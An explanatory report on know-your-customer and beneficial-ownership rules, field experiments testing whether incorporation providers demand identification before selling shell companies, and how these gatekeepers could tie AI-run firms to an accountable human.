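# Know-your-customer checks, shell-company field experiments and the humans behind AI-run firms

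## What must be known about a company's owners, and who must ask?

Banks and certain other businesses must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which means establishing who a customer is and verifying the answer. For a private person, this requires a name, a few personal details and an identity document. For a company, the check extends to its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, who may not be the person named on paper. Governments have built up these rules since the late 1980s, at first mainly to combat drug money and later also terrorist finance and corruption. Political scientists have tested the rules by writing to thousands of firms that sell companies or bank accounts and recording which ones asked for identification.

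The checks also matter for a newer kind of business, the AI-run firm, which is a legally formed business in which AI systems make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. When such a firm cheats a customer or breaks a law, the victim and the authorities need an accountable human, meaning a person they can find, who has the power to stop or change what the firm does and who bears legal consequences for it. Like any other firm, an AI-run firm needs legal existence and a way to receive money. The offices and businesses that provide these already ask, or should ask, who is behind a company.

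### One company, three gates

The law treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and hold a bank account in its own name, so it can hide the people behind it. A shell company has these powers but no substantial business of its own. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that a shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to obtain. They also quote a company seller's pitch that a corporation can serve as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy".

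In an invented case, Joan Pritchard wants to sell refurbished printers online without anyone learning that she is the seller. She starts with an incorporation provider, a business that forms and sells companies for clients (the research literature calls it a "corporate service provider"). She chooses a name, Tern Street Supplies LLC, pays a few hundred dollars by card and receives the founding papers by email. The provider may want a scan of her passport first. Findley and colleagues point out that in many countries nobody regulates these providers and anybody can set up as one. Whether Joan is asked for the scan therefore depends on local law and the provider's habits. For an extra fee, the provider may also supply a nominee, a person or company that acts as director or shareholder in name on someone else's behalf.

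The provider files the papers with the company registry, and the registration creates Tern Street. The registry now holds the company's name, an address (quite possibly the provider's own) and the names of the people local law requires. Only some countries require the beneficial owner's name.

Once it has its certificate, Tern Street opens a bank account. A school orders forty printers and transfers $6,000. The school's bank statement shows a payment to Tern Street Supplies LLC, and if the printers never arrive, the school has only that name and a shared address to work from. An investigator can check the records of the provider, the registry and the bank, but will find Pritchard only if at least one of them recorded her. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020) explain in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* that when a bank does not know the person behind a shell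 company, the account is in practice anonymous, and nobody can trace transfers in or out of it.

The provider, the registry and the bank are all gatekeepers, meaning private or public bodies that can withhold cooperation a firm needs. Some are easier to avoid than others. Pritchard could have skipped the provider by filing the papers herself, but she needed a registry to form a limited liability company, and a company without a bank account will have trouble buying stock or collecting payment from a school.

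### Who counts as a beneficial owner

The US rule for banks, published in the eCFR as *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, defines a beneficial owner by two tests. Under the ownership test, a beneficial owner is anyone who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company's equity, a threshold also common in other countries. Under the control test, it is "a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company. At most four people can each own 25%, and the bank always identifies one person under the control test, so the total is between one and five people. The same person can meet both tests.

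Indirect stakes count, and are calculated by multiplying the percentages along each chain of companies and adding the results. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that wrote the customer due diligence (CDD) rule, gives an example in its *CDD Rule FAQs*. A woman holds 20% of a company through one intermediate firm and 16⅔% through another. Neither stake reaches 25%, but together they make 36⅔%, so the bank needs her name. Two co-investors with 16⅔% each don't have to be listed on the form.

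If Pritchard and four friends each own 20% of Tern Street, none of them reaches the 25% threshold for being named as an owner. The ownership test doesn't apply to nonprofit corporations. If a listed company or regulated bank holds a 25% stake, the customer need not name any individual for that stake. In cases like these, the control person may be the only individual named in the bank's file.

That is awkward for an AI-run firm. Suppose Pritchard, as sole owner, hands over purchasing, pricing, correspondence and payments to an AI system. She still meets the ownership test. The control test requires one individual, and the rule's examples are a chief executive, a treasurer, a managing member or anyone else who regularly performs similar functions. FinCEN expects a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation runs and has access to a range of information about its daily operations.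 All of this depends on an individual performing these functions, but at Tern Street software now performs them.

A company with no human to name cannot honestly complete the form, so a bank that follows the rule cannot open an account for it. Pritchard can truthfully list herself as managing member, and she can presumably switch the system off. The version with five passive investors is more troublesome. None of them owns as much as 25% or runs anything, so the control line will name whoever holds an office on paper, possibly somebody the investors appointed because the form required a name. That line would look as complete as it does on Pritchard's form.

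### From the FATF to the bank counter

The rules that banks follow start with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 that sets the international anti-money-laundering standards. Its Recommendations are not a treaty, but nearly every country has built laws around them. The current set is FATF (2012), which the organisation last amended in June 2026.

Three of the Recommendations concern company owners directly. Recommendation 10 requires financial institutions to identify a customer and its beneficial owner, verify both identities, understand the purpose of the business relationship and keep monitoring it. Recommendation 22 extends these duties to certain other trades, including incorporation providers. Recommendation 24 requires governments to make sure that their authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who owns and controls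 companies. The FATF revised it in March 2022 and added definitions of nominees and of "nominators", the people on whose behalf nominees act.

Under the FATF standard, a bank applies the ownership and control tests in sequence, whereas the US rule applies both at once. The bank first looks for a person with a controlling ownership stake. If there is doubt, or if nobody controls the company through ownership, the bank looks for someone who controls it by other means. If that search fails, the bank records the name of the senior managing official. For an AI-run firm with scattered owners, the bank would probably reach this last step and record someone because of their job title.

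National legislatures have done much of their part, at least on paper. Findley, Gullo and their co-authors draw on a dataset of laws on financial secrecy and money laundering in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015 even the worst-scoring countries had stricter rules than most of the best scorers had in 1990. Offshore centres, which had faced the most pressure, had overtaken most onshore countries on paper.

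Firms come below governments and provide what Findley, Nielson and Sharman call "the last mile" of compliance. National authorities can punish a bank that ignores the rule, and the FATF can blacklist a country where too many banks do. But neither deals with the customer, so if banks and providers do not ask who owns a company, no one else will.

Under the risk-based approach, firms must check riskier customers more closely than safe ones. A village bakery, for example, should face less scrutiny than a month-old company with a foreign owner and a vague account of its business. Since February 2025 the FATF has also required countries to allow and encourage simpler measures where the risk is low. Firms are largely left to sort customers by risk themselves, and the FATF's own leaders have doubted that they do it. Marcus Pleyer, then its president, complained in 2021 that most supervisors and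 compliance officers "take a basic tick-box approach". David Lewis, its executive secretary, spoke in 2019 of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks. Both officials wanted reform and neither was reporting measurements, but the field experiments provide some.

### The US bank rule in late 2026

American banks did not have to identify the beneficial owners of their company customers until 11 May 2018, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements*. The rule that took effect that day covers federally regulated banks, federally insured credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and some futures firms, but not incorporation providers.

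For each beneficial owner, the bank must collect a name, a date of birth, a home or business address, and a Social Security number or, for a foreigner, a passport number or similar identifier. The person opening the account, who need not be an owner, provides this information and certifies it only to the best of their knowledge.

The bank must then verify the identity of each person named, using a photocopy of a driving licence or passport, or a comparison with other sources. This establishes that the person exists and matches the particulars on the form, but not that they own or control the company. The bank, in FinCEN's words, "need not independently investigate the legal entity customer's ownership structure". It may rely on what the customer's representative tells it unless it knows of facts that would reasonably call the information into question. FinCEN does not allow customers to name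 nominees or "straw men", but it makes the customer responsible for leaving them out. A stranger with a genuine licence, whom Tern Street falsely presents as its manager, could therefore pass a check that the bank had carried out correctly. Federal bank examiners might not notice, because FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of their manual, has them assess the bank's written procedures and its overall compliance with the rule (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the underlying statute).

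After the account is open, the bank must monitor it for suspicious transactions and update customer information according to risk. It has no duty to ask about owners again at routine reviews. Until February 2026, a bank had to identify and verify the owners each time a company opened another account. An order that FinCEN issued on 13 February 2026 lets the bank do this only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk-based procedures require it. The change probably matters little for most customers. But if Pritchard handed Tern Street to an AI system in the company's second year, with no change of ownership, opening a second account would no longer by itself prompt the bank to ask who was in control.

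Two further changes are still proposals. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the first, dated 7 April, as a fundamental reform of anti-money-laundering programmes. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, banks would have to take a risk-based approach, directing more attention and resources towards higher-risk customers than towards lower-risk ones. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a running list kept by an association of state credit union supervisors, includes no final version among the federal actions it records up to September.

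The second proposal, of 17 November, would amend the beneficial owner rule itself. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), FinCEN would write the February relief into the rule, confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors warrant it, and stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The proposal would keep the 25% threshold and the single control person. FDIC (2026), the federal deposit insurer and a bank supervisor, welcomed the plan as a way for banks to concentrate on the greatest threats. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

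In August FinCEN permanently exempted US businesses from disclosing their true owners to the government. The exemption deprived banks of a database they had hoped to use for their own checks, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026).

### Why make third parties ask?

Know-your-customer rules make banks police their own customers. *Gatekeepers*, a 1986 article by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, gives the classic account of when such an arrangement makes sense. He uses "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. It is worth considering where penalties on wrongdoers do not deter enough and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse. Even then, it works only if gatekeepers can stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer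 has in the market, and if the law can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

The case for requiring someone to check a company's owners is easy to make. A fine against an empty shell collects nothing, and a provider earns its fee whether or not the client is a crook. AI-run firms strengthen the case because a court can't imprison the software that makes their decisions.

It is difficult to make these checks both reliable and cheap. If one provider turns Pritchard away, she can write to the next one in the search results, and she needs only one that does not ask. A bank can check a passport scan cheaply, but the scan proves very little about who controls the company. To find out who can actually overrule an AI system, the bank would have to read contracts, interview people and perhaps check who holds the passwords, which is far more than the US rule demands for any ordinary company.

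Legislators designed these checks to uncover people who hide behind companies. The owner of an AI-run firm may also be hiding, or may be publicly known but unaware of what the firm is doing. In practice, can the provider, the registry and the bank make such a firm produce an accountable human?

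## How often do incorporation providers ask for identification?

The incorporation provider is the easiest of the three gatekeepers to test, because a researcher can write to one and ask for a company. Jason Sharman, a political scientist then at Griffith University in Australia, first tried this on his own in the late 2000s. He and two American colleagues later repeated it thousands of times, in two rounds about a decade apart. Their counts are the main evidence on how providers respond to a first email from a stranger like Joan Pritchard.

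### Sharman's 54 providers

For *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, Sharman (2010) approached 54 providers in 22 countries. He found the first six in advertisements in *The Economist*, most of the offshore ones in a trade magazine's directory, and the rest in the top results of a Google search for "company incorporation". He wrote under his own name, as an international consultant who wanted confidentiality and a low tax bill. Consultancy is a common cover story for dirty money because the value of advice is hard to judge. He hinted at only a modest amount of business, since his interviews in the trade suggested that providers and banks bend the rules more readily for clients who may bring in tens of millions of dollars.

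Forty-five providers replied with an offer and a price list. Of the others, two did not form companies, and seven either never answered or promised details they never sent. Sharman kept writing to the 45 until he knew what documents each required. Twenty-eight required official identification, typically a notarised copy of his passport and often utility bills to prove his address. The other 17, or 38%, wanted only a credit card and a shipping address. He counted these offers as anonymous because companies can hold credit cards and a third party can lend one. Most of the 17 were in rich countries, not tax havens.

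Sharman then bought three companies, which he and his colleagues did not do in the larger studies. One was André Pascal Enterprises, an English company. He spent 45 minutes on online forms, and a British provider formed the company in less than a day for £515.95. The provider supplied a nominee director and a nominee secretary, and issued bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds the certificate. Sharman signed some papers, but the provider never asked him to prove that the signature was his. Across the whole exercise, an anonymous company cost between $800 and $3,000 up front, slightly less than one from a provider that checked identity. He attributed the difference to the smaller amount of work. Bank accounts were much harder to get, and only five of the 17 providers could offer one without notarised identification.

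Sharman argues that a passport copy on file with a provider can still expose a client who hides behind trusts and holding companies in several countries, because the information can get out in many ways. Governments pressure small jurisdictions, courts order firms to hand over records, and employees steal them. In 2006 Heinrich Kieber, who had worked for the Liechtenstein bank LGT, sold the details of 4,500 accounts to German intelligence for €4.2 million.

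Fifty-four providers are too few for a reliable rate. They were also unusually large and visible, and Sharman argued that firms that advertise to the public, and so to regulators, should be more careful than those that rely on private referrals. He was a law-abiding customer with a small budget who would not forge a document, so if he could get an anonymous company, a criminal presumably could too.

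Journalists and other academics ran similar exercises, all of them small. *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (Sharman, Good Authority, 2016) describes one by a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR. In 2012 the reporter bought a company called Unbelizable in Belize and another called Delawho? in Delaware. The Belize provider followed the identification rule, but the Delaware provider asked no questions.

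### Finding 3,773 providers and inventing 21 customers

By then Sharman had joined two political scientists in the United States, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, to repeat the test on a scale large enough to give usable rates. *Global Shell Games*, the project's first full report, explains why they wrote to providers and not to registries. At the time they knew of only one registry, Jersey's, that held the names of beneficial owners. Police powers mostly stop at the border, and the police can't obtain a name that nobody recorded. One provider had told the researchers in an earlier exchange, "Regarding confidentiality, no information is taken, so none can be given."

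Many countries do not license providers, so no official list exists. The researchers built their own by searching Google for "company formation", "business law" and similar terms for every country in the world. They ended up with 3,773 providers:

- 1,785 in the United States
- 444 in other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries
- 505 in tax havens
- 1,039 in developing countries

Some of the providers were specialists, and others were law firms that form companies on the side. Almost half were American, which affects every "global" figure from the study. The figures are averages over the providers found through a web search, with no extra weight for those that form thousands of companies a year.

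The researchers wrote to these providers as 21 invented consultants, each with a common male name from his supposed home country. Eight came from small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden and New Zealand, and eight from countries with a reputation for corruption. Four came from countries that the researchers expected providers to associate with terrorism, and one was American. The team wrote 12 versions of the request and assigned them to providers at random. In the plain version, a consultant from one of the eight low-corruption countries simply asked for a company. In other versions, for example, the consultant mentioned the international rules or offered extra money for confidentiality.

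A plain request from "Lennart Andersson" of Sweden is typical. He says he is a consultant with two associates and several clients in the provider's region. He finds his taxes a burden and wants to limit his liability and keep the business confidential. He asks "what identifying documents you will require and what the costs will be", and adds that he travels a lot and prefers email. His English contains deliberate mistakes ("I am a Sweden resident"), as does that of the other consultants presented as non-native speakers.

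Nothing in this message is improper. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which analyses part of the same data, points out that a customer may legitimately want limited liability, lower taxes and confidentiality. The breach occurs when the customer explicitly asks to avoid identification or the provider fails to require it. A provider could therefore welcome Andersson's business and still pass the test by asking for a certified copy of his passport.

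The team tried to avoid discovery. According to Allred and colleagues, the researchers learned how real clients write through dozens of interviews with providers and visits to trade conferences. They drafted 33 different English texts in case providers forwarded the messages to one another. Assistants at Brigham Young University in Utah sent the messages through proxy servers so that they seemed to come from Europe or East Asia. According to *Appendices* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014), which accompanies their later book, 25 assistants worked on the project over about two years, and the correspondence ran from March 2011 to July 2012.

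The assistants sent a reminder if a provider did not reply within about a week, and asked about documents again if the reply skipped that question. Each provider received two approaches at least three months apart, so that nobody would connect the two consultants. Once the assistants knew what the provider required, the consultant wrote back that his needs had been met.

The researchers bought nothing, because signing legal papers in a false name would have been a crime. A provider could therefore have promised a company without documents and then demanded a passport at the last step. Allred and colleagues think this is unlikely. They say Sharman's earlier audit went through to the final step with 45 providers, and none changed its requirements along the way. Providers also said in interviews that they want all the paperwork as early as possible, because they lose customers when they send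 mixed messages. This argument is reasonable, but 45 providers is a small sample for a claim about thousands.

A university ethics board approved the deception. The researchers estimated that each reply took a provider three to five minutes. They destroyed all information that could identify individual firms so that nobody could be punished for an answer, which also meant that regulators could not use the data to pursue providers that had offered anonymous companies.

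### Sorting the answers

Two assistants independently assigned each exchange to one of five categories, following a written manual, and a senior researcher settled the disagreements.

**No reply** was by far the most common outcome and the hardest to interpret, because a careful provider might ignore a customer who looked suspicious. To check, the team wrote to the silent providers under another name and asked only whether they were still in business and taking customers. Of those that had never answered, 91% in the international sample and 92% in the American one ignored this harmless question too, so most of the silence had little to do with caution.

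Some providers refused because they were busy or did not want the work, and others because they suspected fraud. One told a consultant called Mikkel that he would die poor and sad, and added, "I will be leaving you nothing in my will." An American provider told a consultant with a terrorism-risk profile that the request might well be a front for terrorist funding, but then said he would not consider it for less than $5,000 a month and invited a serious proposal.

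A provider counted as **compliant** only if it asked for a notarised or otherwise certified copy of a government-issued photo document. One provider in St Kitts asked for certified copies of the customer's passport or driving licence and of two utility bills. It also asked for two reference letters, one from a bank, both sent directly by their writers.

A **partly compliant** provider asked for some identification but did not require it to be certified. Usually a plain scan of a passport would be enough. A scan gives investigators a lead, but it is easier to fake than a notarised copy.

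**Non-compliant** providers offered to form the company without proof of identity. One wrote, "All that you need to do is to provide the name you want." Another sent the customer to a ten-minute online order form. A third, answering a consultant with a terrorism-risk profile, offered to file the company anonymously for an extra $25.

The published accounts differ slightly on what separates partial compliance from non-compliance. In the first report, any identity document was enough for partial compliance, whereas Allred and colleagues required a photo document. A provider that asked only for a utility bill could count as partly compliant under the first definition and non-compliant under the second. Such cases were probably rare, since providers usually ask for a passport.

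### Where 22% and 48% come from

In their 2022 comparison of the two rounds, Findley and colleagues report the outcomes of 7,146 approaches from the first round. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Outcome | Approaches | Share of all approaches | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 61% | – |
| Refusal | 747 | 10% | 27% |
| Compliant or partly compliant | 1,418 | 20% | 51% |
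| Non-compliant | 616 | 9% | 22% |

Almost every account of the study reports that 22% of replies in this round required no identification. The 7,146 inquiries drew 2,781 replies, while 4,365 received no reply. Of the replies, 616 were offers that required no proof of identity.

The second figure is the 48% of replies that fell short of the international standard. It combines the 616 replies from providers that asked for nothing with roughly 730 partly compliant replies (10.2% of all approaches) from providers that accepted uncertified documents. Together these make about 1,350 of the 2,781 replies, so providers that asked for nothing account for a little under half of the failures.

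The 22% figure is the more robust of the two, because offering to form a company for someone who has shown no identification falls short on any reading of the rules. Whether accepting an uncertified passport scan is a failure depends on how strictly one reads them. American banks may verify a customer from a photocopy of a driving licence, so by that standard many of the partly compliant providers did roughly what a bank would do.

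Both figures count refusals as good behaviour, which makes sense for a regulator. For a customer, the replies from providers that were willing to sell are more informative. There were 2,034 of these, and in 30% of them the provider asked for no identification. In a little over a third, the provider would have accepted uncertified documents, and in about another third it insisted on certified ones.

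The tally pools all 12 versions of the email, including those meant to alarm the provider, but the plain version alone gives a similar result. In the first report's tables, it produced 189 non-compliant replies from 1,947 approaches, or 9.7%, against 8.6% for all versions together. Excluding the large American sample makes more difference, lowering the share of replies that required no identification from 22% to about 16%.

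None of the categories records whether the provider found the beneficial owner. As at a bank, a certified passport copy doesn't show whether the customer is the beneficial owner, and the emails gave providers no particular reason to look further, since Andersson presented himself as the customer. The experiment therefore measured only whether a human being must identify himself, which is the first step of a KYC check.

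### The Dodgy Shopping Count

To make the results easier to grasp, the researchers convert each non-compliance rate into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach to get one non-compliant reply. It is one divided by the rate per approach:

Dodgy Shopping Count = 1 ÷ (non-compliant replies ÷ all approaches)

The count is the number of approaches divided by the number of offers made without identification. If 5% of approaches bring such an offer, the count is 20. A low count means anonymous companies are easy to find. In the first round, 7,146 approaches brought 616 such offers, which gives a count of 11.6. The 2022 paper reports it as 11.

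The denominator includes providers that never answered. The researchers in effect count silence, refusal and partial compliance as successes of the system, because the customer doesn't get a company without identification in any of these cases. This is generous, because most of the silent providers also ignored a harmless question. Among providers that do reply, a customer needs only four or five answers on average to find one that asks for no identification.

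Published totals for the first round vary. The first report gives 7,466 approaches to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. The 2014 book of the same name, *Global Shell Games* by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, gives 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a short research brief by Zimmerman, gives the same numbers of emails and firms as the book but lists 180 countries. The percentages barely depend on which total is used, and an advantage of the tally of 7,146 is that its outcomes add up to the total.

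Other articles cover only parts of the project. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) reports on 1,264 firms, and Allred and colleagues report on 1,639. In the data Allred and colleagues used, 48% of replies fell short of full compliance, the same share as in the full tally. But about 17% of replies required no photo identification and 31% accepted an uncertified document, compared with 22% and 26% in the full tally, so anonymous companies were noticeably easier to get there.

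### The second round, 2020–21

Governments passed many new laws on company ownership between the two rounds, especially around 2012 and 2013, when the FATF was revising its Recommendations. If those laws had changed what providers do, the second round should have shown it.

The researchers searched more thoroughly this time and found more than 6,000 providers, many of which they reserved for a separate experiment on bank accounts. By October 2021 they had made slightly more than 5,400 approaches seeking only a company. The design was much the same as before, but they approached each provider at least three times instead of twice. Findley and colleagues compared the results with those of the earlier experiment.

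| Outcome, as a share of all approaches | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Compliant | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Partly compliant | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Non-compliant | 8.7% | 10% |
| Dodgy Shopping Count | about 11 | about 10 |

(The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100, and the first-round figures differ slightly from those that follow from the raw counts.)

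Non-compliance rose by just over one percentage point, which moved the Dodgy Shopping Count from about 11 to about 10. The researchers say that such differences may be too small to mean much. The drop in full compliance is harder to dismiss, since the share of approaches that led to a request for certified documents fell by more than two-fifths.

Refusals rose by almost exactly as much as full compliance fell. Some careful providers may have stopped asking unknown foreigners for notarised passports and started turning them away instead. If so, the outcome for an anonymous customer would be the same, and the fall in compliance would look worse than it was. The data are not enough to tell, because the study compares two pools of providers and does not follow the same firms over time.

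Among all replies, the share that required less than certified identification stayed near 48%, while the share that required no identification rose from 22% to about 26%. Among providers willing to sell a company, the share that required none rose from about 30% to about 40%. An offer made in 2020–21 was therefore more likely than one made a decade earlier to require no identification, even though the chance of getting such an offer from any one email had hardly changed.

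Findley and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, mainly because the two lists of providers differ. The researchers had no register to draw on, so both lists are convenience samples of the providers they could find. The more exacting second search may have brought in more firms that serve only domestic clients and never answer foreigners. The industry had also changed, as new providers had opened and others had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference between the rounds came from these changes.

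Having more firms that never answer foreigners would lower the non-compliance rate, because they add to the denominator without adding any non-compliant replies. The rate rose anyway, but the new list may also contain more careless firms than the old one, and the results don't rule that out.

The study design also leaves out the main reform of the decade, the public registers in which Britain and the European Union had begun to require companies to declare their beneficial owners. A provider that passed a declared name to such a register without asking for an identity document would still count as non-compliant. The researchers leave open whether that is a flaw in their study or in registers that accept names without proof.

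Comparing the two rounds, the researchers found no sign that anonymous companies had become harder to buy by email after ten years of new legislation.

### Evidence since 2021

The 2020–21 round appears to be the latest large test of providers. The more recent material is individual cases and descriptions of the trade, which can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

*The gatekeepers who help open America to oligarchs and scammers*, an investigation by the journalists' network ICIJ, describes Cyndy Jackson, who was 77 and had spent 30 years as the official representative of companies in a rural part of the United States. She represented more than 350 of them. "You just have to kind of go on trust," she told the reporters. Her state required no training or procedure for vetting owners, so she relied on the internet and gut instinct.

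Tax Policy Associates' *Who's behind the fake banks on Companies House?* (2025) traces a series of companies with the names of real banks to one man, who registered them with the help of a legitimate incorporation provider. One was UBS GROUP AG LTD, which Companies House, the British registry, incorporated on 28 February 2023. After the authorities caught him, he did it again. The names should have stopped anyone who read them, but a passport check alone might not have helped, because he could have shown a genuine passport and still used a bank's name.

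Providers' business model may explain how such an order gets through. According to the *Economic Crime Supervision Handbook* of HMRC, the British tax authority, providers typically work through online platforms whose software can submit applications directly to Companies House. Many depend on low prices and high sales, and some form more than 1,000 legal entities a month. At that volume, a provider is unlikely to discuss a customer's circumstances by email, as the researchers' consultants tried to do. The customer fills in a form and must prove their identity only if the form requires it. An online form could require identification more consistently than a hurried clerk would, or not require it from any customer. The two rounds of emails give little indication of which is more common.

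## What makes an incorporation provider comply?

A provider that doesn't ask for a passport may not know the rule, may not fear whoever enforces it, or may just want the sale. The first round of emails can partly separate these explanations, because the researchers varied the wording and assigned each version to providers at random. The groups should then have differed only in the email they received, so any gap in their answers too large to be chance must come from the wording. The researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

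The baseline is the plain email. The table's results come from the project's first report and cover an international sample with only 63 American firms. Findley and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on 1,722 other American firms. All figures are shares of approaches, including those that nobody answered.

| Version of the email (international sample) | Approaches | No reply | Refusal | Certified ID required | No ID required | Dodgy Shopping Count |
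|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| Names the FATF standard | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 9.0% | 11.2 |
| Adds legal penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 13.2 |
| Offers extra money | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 16.6 |
| Signs of corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 11.3 |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 18.5 |

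(The remaining approaches drew replies that asked for uncertified documents.)

### Telling providers about the rule

In one version, the consultant wrote that, according to his internet searches, the FATF requires disclosure of identifying information, but that he would rather not provide any if possible. If providers break the rule because they don't know it, telling them about it should have increased compliance. Allred and colleagues mention a later survey in which roughly 70% of firms were unaware of the global standards.

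The reminder made little difference. Anonymous offers rose from 8.7% of approaches to 9.0%, and demands for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 16.9%. Among the American firms, anonymous offers fell from 11.1% to 9.8%. None of these changes is significant.

These results do not rule out an effect from the reminder. With 391 emails in the group, a rough calculation from the counts suggests that anonymous offers could have risen or fallen by about three percentage points. For certified documents, an improvement of more than two or three points would be hard to reconcile with the fall that the researchers observed.

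Another version added that violations of the standard may bring legal penalties. In their 2013 article, Findley and colleagues found that this warning made providers significantly less likely to reply and also less likely to comply. In the 2017 analysis by Allred and colleagues, demands for certified documents fell from 19.5% to 16.4%, but the change was not significant. The only significant change was a drop in refusals from 10.7% to 7.7%, although a warning should increase them. The papers draw on the same project, so they are not independent tests. They seem to differ mainly over whether a fall of about three percentage points is distinguishable from chance. None of the papers found that the threat made providers more careful.

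The third appeal was to good behaviour. The consultant noted that most countries had signed up to the standards and wrote that, as reputable businessmen, "we both want to do the right thing", but he still asked to avoid giving personal details. The 2013 article reports some evidence that this version significantly increased non-compliance. In the 2017 data, non-compliance rose from 8.4% to 9.8% of approaches, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

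In all three versions, a customer mentioned the rule and then hoped to get around it, which a provider might have read as a warning or as an invitation. The experiment did not test other kinds of reminder, such as a letter from a regulator or a required field on an order form. It does suggest that ignorance of the rule is a poor explanation for anonymous offers, since providers made them about as often when the customer mentioned the rule as when the customer did not.

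### The taxman and the tip

American firms received a version naming a domestic enforcer, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. Anonymous offers fell significantly, from 11.1% of approaches to 7.6%, and the Dodgy Shopping Count rose from 9 to 13.2. No other mention of rules or enforcement made anonymous companies significantly harder to get.

Accounts differ on whether mentioning the IRS improved compliance. *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) concludes that it reduced anonymous offers but also lowered compliance. Zimmerman, summarising the same project, writes that it significantly increased compliance. Both readings are possible from the counts. The share of approaches that got no reply rose from 72.6% with the plain email to 79.9% with the IRS version, while outright refusals fell from 12.8% to 9.8%. Demands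 for certified documents were negligible in both cases, at three in 829 approaches and two in 553 respectively.

Some firms evidently chose not to reply because the email mentioned the IRS. Most providers that don't reply ignore everybody, but the researchers assigned the emails at random, so that can't explain the extra seven points of non-response. A person looking for an anonymous company would have had a harder time, which is a gain. But hardly any more providers found out who the customer was, and an honest customer who sent the same email would also have been ignored.

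The researchers sent the IRS version only to American firms and the FATF penalty version only to the international sample, so they did not test the two threats on the same providers. The results fit the idea that providers respond to an authority that can audit them and not to a distant body like the FATF, but they don't establish it.

When the consultant offered to pay a premium for confidentiality, which international guidance lists as a warning sign, demands for certified documents fell significantly, from 18.9% to 14.2%. The first report concludes that a significant proportion of providers "can be bribed". That may be too strong, because anonymous offers also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though not significantly. A customer who offered a premium would, if anything, have needed more emails to find a provider that asked for nothing. Silence and refusals both increased a little. Some providers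 may have relaxed their demands for the money, and others may have backed away from a customer who offered it, but the counts can't separate the two reactions.

### Suspicious customers

Under the risk-based approach, providers should ask higher-risk customers more questions. The researchers designed two of their customers to raise concerns that a compliance officer should recognise.

The first type came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, where bribery is common. "Abdullo Ogorodov" of Uzbekistan, for example, wanted confidentiality "in case of any complications down the road". Fewer providers replied to such customers. In the international sample, the share that did not reply rose from 44.9% for the plain email to 53.6%, and demands for certified documents fell significantly, from 18.9% to 15.2%. Offers to form an anonymous company barely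 changed, at 8.9% compared with 8.7%. In the American sample, refusals fell from 12.8% to 9.8%. The providers that dropped out were therefore mainly ones that would otherwise have asked for documents or refused, and Ogorodov's chance of finding a careless provider was about the same as Lennart Andersson's.

The second type was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and consulted for Muslim aid organisations. This profile had the largest effect in the experiment. Offers of anonymous companies fell from 8.7% to 5.4% in the international sample and from 11.1% to 5.8% in the American one. Both drops were statistically significant. This customer needed 17 or 18 approaches on average to find an anonymous company, up from about 9 in the United States and between 11 and 12 elsewhere.

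Most of that effect came from unanswered emails, which reached 58% internationally and 82% in the United States. Providers that did reply asked much the same questions as they did for the plain email. Of the 178 international replies, 37% required certified documents and 13% required nothing, compared with 34% and 16% for the plain email. This comparison is weaker than the others because the email itself influenced who replied. So providers seem to have screened these customers by not answering them, and seldom by checking them more closely. The 2015 article accordingly reports both fewer anonymous offers and lower compliance for this profile.

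It is also unclear whether the silence reflects a judgement about risk. The profile combined nationality, residence and a Muslim charity, so a provider that disliked any of these would have stayed silent, just like one following the FATF's guidance. The second round, in 2020–21, also varied customers' nationality and apparent risk. Findley and colleagues report in their 2022 comparison that providers were largely insensitive to risk in both rounds.

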